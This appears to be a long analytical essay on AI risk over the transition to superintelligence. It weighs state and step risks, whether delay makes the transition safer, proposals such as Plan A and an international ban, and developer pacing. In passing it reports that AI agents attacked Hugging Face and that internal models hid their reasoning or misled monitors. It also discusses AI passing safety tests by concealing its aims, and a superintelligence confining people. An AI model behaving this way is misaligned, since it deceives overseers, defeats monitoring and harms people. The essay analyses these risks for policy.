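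If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the danger wouldn't end once superintelligence arrived. People could survive its arrival with well-behaved AI and still lose control in the decades that followed. It would also be hard to say when the danger had been greatest, because the last chance to reverse that loss of control might pass unnoticed.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a sudden transition. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. Their view still allows for large effects. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

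They expect the transformation to be slow because a technology passes through several stages before it changes the world. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool widely is diffusion. Companies have to redesign how they work and deal with regulation, and a better model doesn't make all of that happen at once.

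In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, an index of the essays on his and Kapoor's website, lists one from August 2026 that used two case studies to argue that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

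Three months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes this exception more pressing. The finding doesn't show that the discontinuity has arrived, because people at the company still direct the research. But the normal-technology view now depends heavily on how long they continue to direct it.

The argument from slow diffusion also has a limit. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI before causing harm. For misuse, they therefore argue instead that societies can strengthen their defenses. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI is unusually dangerous because its new abilities can surprise even its developers.

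A misaligned AI wouldn't have to wait for companies to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need a company to redesign its workflow around them first. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, and it would limit how much of the economy AI controlled at the beginning. But it is a weaker reason to expect that people would lose control slowly, if they lost it at all.

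On the normal-technology view, AI's dangers would resemble those of other powerful technologies, which societies have to keep managing. There would be no short dangerous transition followed by a safe period.

### If a far superior system withdrew

If a far superior system does appear but then leaves Earth and takes no further part in human affairs, how well people manage without it would depend partly on how long it had stayed.

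If a superintelligence had run the power grids and food supply for 20 years, few people might still know how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that skills can decline even before AI takes over a job, because once people expect AI to do it, companies have less reason to train staff and individuals have less reason to learn. Sotos is skeptical of a similar worry about the internet, because civilization got along well enough without global dependence on it in 1995. But people in 1995 had the equipment and habits for living that way, whereas a city that suddenly lost its automated food deliveries could not return to the old system within days.

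The system might leave simpler AI and ordinary software running, which could be enough to keep basic services going. But if it had no interest in people, it would have no reason to plan a careful handover.

If the system left early, it would cause less disruption because people would have had less time to become dependent on it. But its makers would still have their staff, their data centers and a good reason to try again, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that escapes to the woods. Other companies and governments would also have learned that superintelligence was possible, and the transition would start again.

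A step risk that keeps recurring behaves like a state risk. If each new superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and otherwise leaves, humanity has a 59% chance of surviving five of them and a 35% chance of surviving ten. If one appeared every ten years, the risk would be about 65% per century, more than three times the 20% that Thorstad uses as an example of a pessimistic estimate.

The real risk might fall as developers gain experience, or every kind of superintelligence might prefer to leave. But the first system's harmless departure would be weak evidence about the second, because developers would change the design to make the next one stay, selecting against the trait that had kept people safe. People could agree never to build another, but their safety would then depend on keeping that agreement for as long as anyone had the means to build one.

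The system could also break the cycle by staying and preventing people from building a rival. It would then still have to take people into account, because it would need to watch their laboratories and chip factories and have a policy for dealing with any forbidden project it found. Bernard asks which freedoms people would have to give up in return for protection, even if the AI protecting them were aligned, and at what point that loss would become unacceptable.

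The reassuring picture depends on a system that pays enough attention to prevent rivals and restrains people gently, but otherwise leaves them alone. Such a system is possible, but indifference alone wouldn't produce it. Either the system would have to care somewhat about people, or gentle methods would have to happen to be the easiest.

### What survival without power would be worth

If people do get this outcome, they will live on Earth in peace and comfort, but an AI will control the rest of the solar system and never let them challenge it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three things that a catastrophe can damage: biological survival, the capacities of civilization and meaningful human agency. Here people would survive and perhaps keep much of civilization's capacities, but they would lose most of their meaningful agency. Sienicki and Sienicki don't try to combine the three into one score,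 so how bad this would be depends on what a person values.

Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today could reasonably think that those people had kept most of what matters. Almost nobody has real influence over world affairs now, but many people still have good lives because of their health, work and the people they love. If an AI left these things alone, most days might feel much the same as before. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, the galaxies that humanity never settled would be no great loss, because the people who might have lived there will never exist to miss them. Schmidhuber's comment that humans won't play a big role in the future, "but that's ok", fits this attitude.

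Others count the lost future as a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom's standard definition of existential catastrophe, which Thorstad quotes, includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Kulveit and colleagues say that even if living standards never fell, people would suffer an enormous loss if they could no longer direct resources toward goals they chose.

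The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. His argument values the survival of the remaining 1% mainly for the long future their descendants could have after rebuilding. If an AI confined people to Earth forever, humanity would survive, but its future would be much smaller.

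Thorstad's model helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose people face a risk of 0.1% per century whether or not they control their future. If every century is worth *v* in both cases, the future is worth 999*v*, and losing control doesn't reduce that value. But if people in control would settle so many worlds that each century was worth a million times *v*, surviving without control would preserve only a millionth of the value. Someone who adds up value in this way would consider that outcome almost as bad as extinction. Bernard notes that such sums rest on disputed assumptions, including that the extra lives would be good and that adding good lives makes the world better.

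Even a person who cares only about survival has a reason to want some power, because people without it can't protect themselves if their situation changes. An AI that has ignored Earth for a thousand years might find a use for the sunlight that reaches it in the next century. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who lose enough power may become unable even to keep themselves alive. If there were a 1% chance each century that the AI would stop sparing people, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average, and people would have no way to reduce that risk.

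## Whether a faster or slower transition is safer

People who agree that the transition is the most dangerous period can still disagree about how fast to go through it. Waiting gives developers time to make the transition safer, but it also exposes people for longer to the risk of nuclear war and other ongoing risks that an aligned superintelligence might remove.

### How much a delay has to achieve

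Suppose that the state risk is 0.1% a year and that building superintelligence now carries a step risk of 10%. If developers wait ten years, humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving the wait. Let *p*′ be the step risk at the end of it. The delay raises the overall chance of survival only if

exp(−0.01) × (1 − *p*′) > 0.90

so *p*′ has to be below about 9.1%. Ten years of safety research would need to remove only about a tenth of the original risk.

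This argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence would end the state risk. If nuclear war and pandemics stayed just as likely afterwards, people would face the same yearly risk whether they waited or not, so waiting wouldn't lower their chance of survival. The argument therefore gives little reason to hurry to someone who expects a far superior system to ignore people, because such a system wouldn't protect them.

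Stephen McAleese's 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* made an early comparison of this kind. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. He used Toby Ord's estimates for the state risks, such as one in 1,000 per century for nuclear war, which add up to about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If the state risks were the only dangers of waiting, humanity could wait 1,000 years.

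McAleese thought the best argument for speed came from other step risks, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, because superintelligence might help people get through them if it came first. Ord's figures for these risks add up to about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is only about 0.08 percentage points a year, so on McAleese's figures a delay would still lower the total risk. He expected the benefit of delay to end eventually, as alignment research became harder, and advised against waiting for centuries.

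He called his estimates very uncertain. If alignment research were ten times less effective than he guessed, the case for delay would barely hold. A delay could also raise the step risk if chips kept getting cheaper during it, because many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer.

### Three periods that can be long or short

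A call to slow down could be about any of three periods:

- the time before near-peer systems exist
- the time people spend with near-peer systems, if they hold AI at about that level
- the time it takes to get from there to far superior systems.

Delaying near-peer systems mainly gives researchers more time to study weaker ones, which may not be very informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he says, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

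This is a reason to spend a long time with near-peer systems. The argument about conflict is a reason to spend a short time with them, since every extra month gives a misaligned AI, or a government afraid of a rival's AI, another chance to attack. The table shows how far the step risk would have to fall from 10% to make a stay at this level worthwhile, if the stay carried a yearly risk of either 0.1% or 2%:

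| Time spent with near-peer systems | At 0.1% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | below 9.9% | below 8.2% |
| 5 years | below 9.5% | below 0.5% |
| 10 years | below 9.1% | never worthwhile |

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests a way to reconcile the two considerations. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the system that matters and use it to help them. Progress would be very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, then slow down as the easier problems ran out. A short stay would therefore provide most of the benefit. If staying one year halved the step risk to 5%, it would be well worth a 2% risk. Staying another four years would not be worthwhile, even if it removed the remaining 5%, because it would add nearly 8% risk.

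The windfall depends on tests that reveal whether a system is dangerous. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. A system that recognized the test and hid its aims would pass more often than that. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers have seen signs of such concealment in the companies' most advanced internal models, which have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it.

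The case for moving slowly is stronger for the stage between near-peer and far superior systems. Tests on one model are better evidence about the next if the two are similar, and a gradual shift in power eases the commitment problem between people and AI. A company could therefore reasonably want to reach near-peer systems quickly, study them for a year and then improve them in small steps. Because this plan is fast in one stage and slow in the next, calling it simply "fast" or "slow" would be misleading.

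### Growth as an argument for speed

One argument for speed applies to technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stopping progress is not safe once a dangerous technology exists, since a world that stopped inventing things today would still have nuclear weapons. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner. It also makes people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, although risk may rise before it falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

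The 2024 version of the paper adds that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. If humanity has to pass through ten stages, each lasting ten years and carrying a state risk of 0.1% a year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving them all. At twice the speed, the chance is about 95%.

However, this reasoning applies only to state risks. If the danger instead came from entering each stage, with a 1% risk each time, the chance of survival would be 90% at any speed. If haste doubled that risk to 2%, the chance of survival would fall to 82%. The 2024 argument is also about speeding up every kind of technology equally, whereas an AI race could speed up AI's abilities much more than the means of controlling them.

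Another objection is that wealth may not make countries more careful. A commenter in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of being conquered can lead governments to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the original 2020 paper that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research quickly becomes less productive.

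### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom also counts the people who would die during a delay, about 170,000 a day, whom the survival formula leaves out. He prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as its opponents sometimes do.

His simplest model asks how long people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, he gives them an average of 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

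(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice is really about when to build it, because waiting could make it safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk afterwards, so that *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

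*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. His formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

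The percentages at the top are shares of the remaining risk. When safety improves very quickly, people don't have to wait long, and when it improves very slowly, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. Long waits remain uncommon when Bostrom adds refinements such as valuing later years less and treating life after superintelligence as better. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach human-level AI quickly, then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully.

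These waits are short mainly because the model uses a 2.5% yearly risk of death, 25 times the 0.1% in the survival formula. The 2.5% is each person's risk, mostly from disease and old age. Those deaths don't endanger humanity's survival, because other people are being born.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years, even for people now alive. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Bostrom gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual death rate in the formula, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about four years instead of launching at once.

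Bostrom counts only longer and better lives for people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations does not affect the result. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue this is the correct stance. *Full speed ahead*, by Haggstrom, nevertheless treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits only half of Bostrom's advice, since he also wants developers to be ready to pause near the end.

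That pause may be the hardest part of Bostrom's plan to achieve. He notes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Companies racing to human-level AI might reach it so close together that none felt able to stop, and the rapid development he proposes would then happen without the pause.

Binder (2021) uses the model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* to suggest that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage some of them to launch AGI sooner.

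### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Plan A is what the group recommends, not what it expects to happen.

Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Companies in several countries would improve their systems slowly, and each side could verify the slowdown. They would publish everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their safety work.

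Under Plan A, the economy would still grow quickly. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a ban on runaway intelligence explosions followed by a cautious decade with powerful AI, in which the economy roughly doubles every year. Many of the benefits Bostrom hopes for might therefore arrive before superintelligence.

The plan mostly lengthens the period in which AI systems are near-peers of humans or are advancing beyond that level. People would face the dangers of that period for years, but they would have more time to learn and could advance in smaller steps. This is reasonable if the agreement itself reduces the dangers, for instance by ending the race that leads companies to replace models so quickly. But if a misaligned AI or a frightened government remained just as likely to attack in any given year, the plan would be a bad one,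 because either would have ten years in which to do it.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers would probably discover a much more efficient learning algorithm, after which limits on large data centers would achieve little. The reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish. One Plan A author replied that the plan was already meant to slow work on algorithms, and that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

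The other objection arose when the first reader suggested placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. This openness would make verification easier, but both governments would also learn of any efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

Some people think 2040 is too soon. The scenario includes a "Plan S", which one supporter described as trying to gain more than 25 years. That supporter also suggested limiting the supply of computing power, which alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another reader wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, so they might handle superintelligence more wisely. The author doubted this could reach the whole population in under about 40 years, and pointed out that enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster.

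### An international ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban with no fixed end. Bostrom says the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. He adds that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how governments could enforce a similar policy. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in each training run and restrict dangerous research. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips to verify that everyone complied. People could keep using today's beneficial AI.

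Such a long delay is easy to support if the step risk is high. If the step risk were 95% now, waiting 100 years at a state risk of 0.1% a year would be worthwhile even if it lowered the step risk only to 94%. Someone who puts the step risk at 2% would never accept the same wait, because the state risk alone would total nearly 10%.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. A limit on computation would become less effective as training methods improved, because developers could build more capable models without exceeding it. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The restrictions on research would therefore matter a great deal, but papers and small experiments are much harder to track than data centers.

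Bostrom worries that a ban could do harm whether its enforcement is weak or strong. Weak enforcement would leave development to secret programs and the least cooperative countries. Strong enforcement might require a global control apparatus that became oppressive, or turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. Under a permanent ban, people would face the other state risks indefinitely without a superintelligence's help. Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

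### Rivals who do not slow down

Whether delay is safer depends on how likely a developer who refuses to take part is to build superintelligence first, and on how much riskier its system would be. Suppose a careful developer could build superintelligence now with a 10% step risk or in ten years with a 5% step risk, but waiting might let a less careful rival build it first with a 20% step risk. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, waiting improves the chance of survival only if the rival has less than about a 27% chance of getting there first. If the rival's step risk were 10%, the same as the careful developer's now, that limit would rise to about 82%.

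AI companies and governments have reacted differently to proposals for a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call to slow down in Amodei's September essay. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Each government could cite the other's refusal as a reason for its own.

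In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he worries about autocratic states. But he wants companies to slow down during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would combine this with chip export controls and stronger protection against model theft, so that China can't use the delay to overtake the United States and its allies.

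A country that leads in AI can slow down until its rival catches up, which Bostrom calls burning a lead. This needs no agreement with the rival, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when the lead is gone. But a country with a six-month lead can't use it to wait ten years. Longer delays would need an agreement between the United States and China. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't commit either country to slowing down.

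### What developers now do about pace

Developers have made some changes voluntarily. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary from December 2026, Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but has put this off until January. It wants to use the extra time, six weeks or more, to work on security and alignment. The commentary objects that Anthropic is the only source for both dates, so nobody outside the company can check the delay. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

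Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that several companies could share, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it is further trained to do tasks. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. According to IT之家, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine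 several measures, including direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

### Why keeping a model internal does not remove the risk

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates, reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others say the companies should stop training new ones.

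Withholding a model reduces some dangers, because criminals can't ask it for help with a cyberattack unless they steal it. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

Internal use of AI also drives an intelligence explosion, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to such use. If a company delays releases but not research, the transition looks slower to the public but continues at full speed. Governments and outside researchers then have less chance to learn from the systems, and the company's leaders gain a growing advantage over everyone else.

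A rule about internal use would address this more directly. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable, and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could almost double it. The effect would be smaller in practice because the previous model could keep working during the wait.

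Anthropic's rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment. An objection in the commentary is that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could check those decisions if they had the employee-like access he promised. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.
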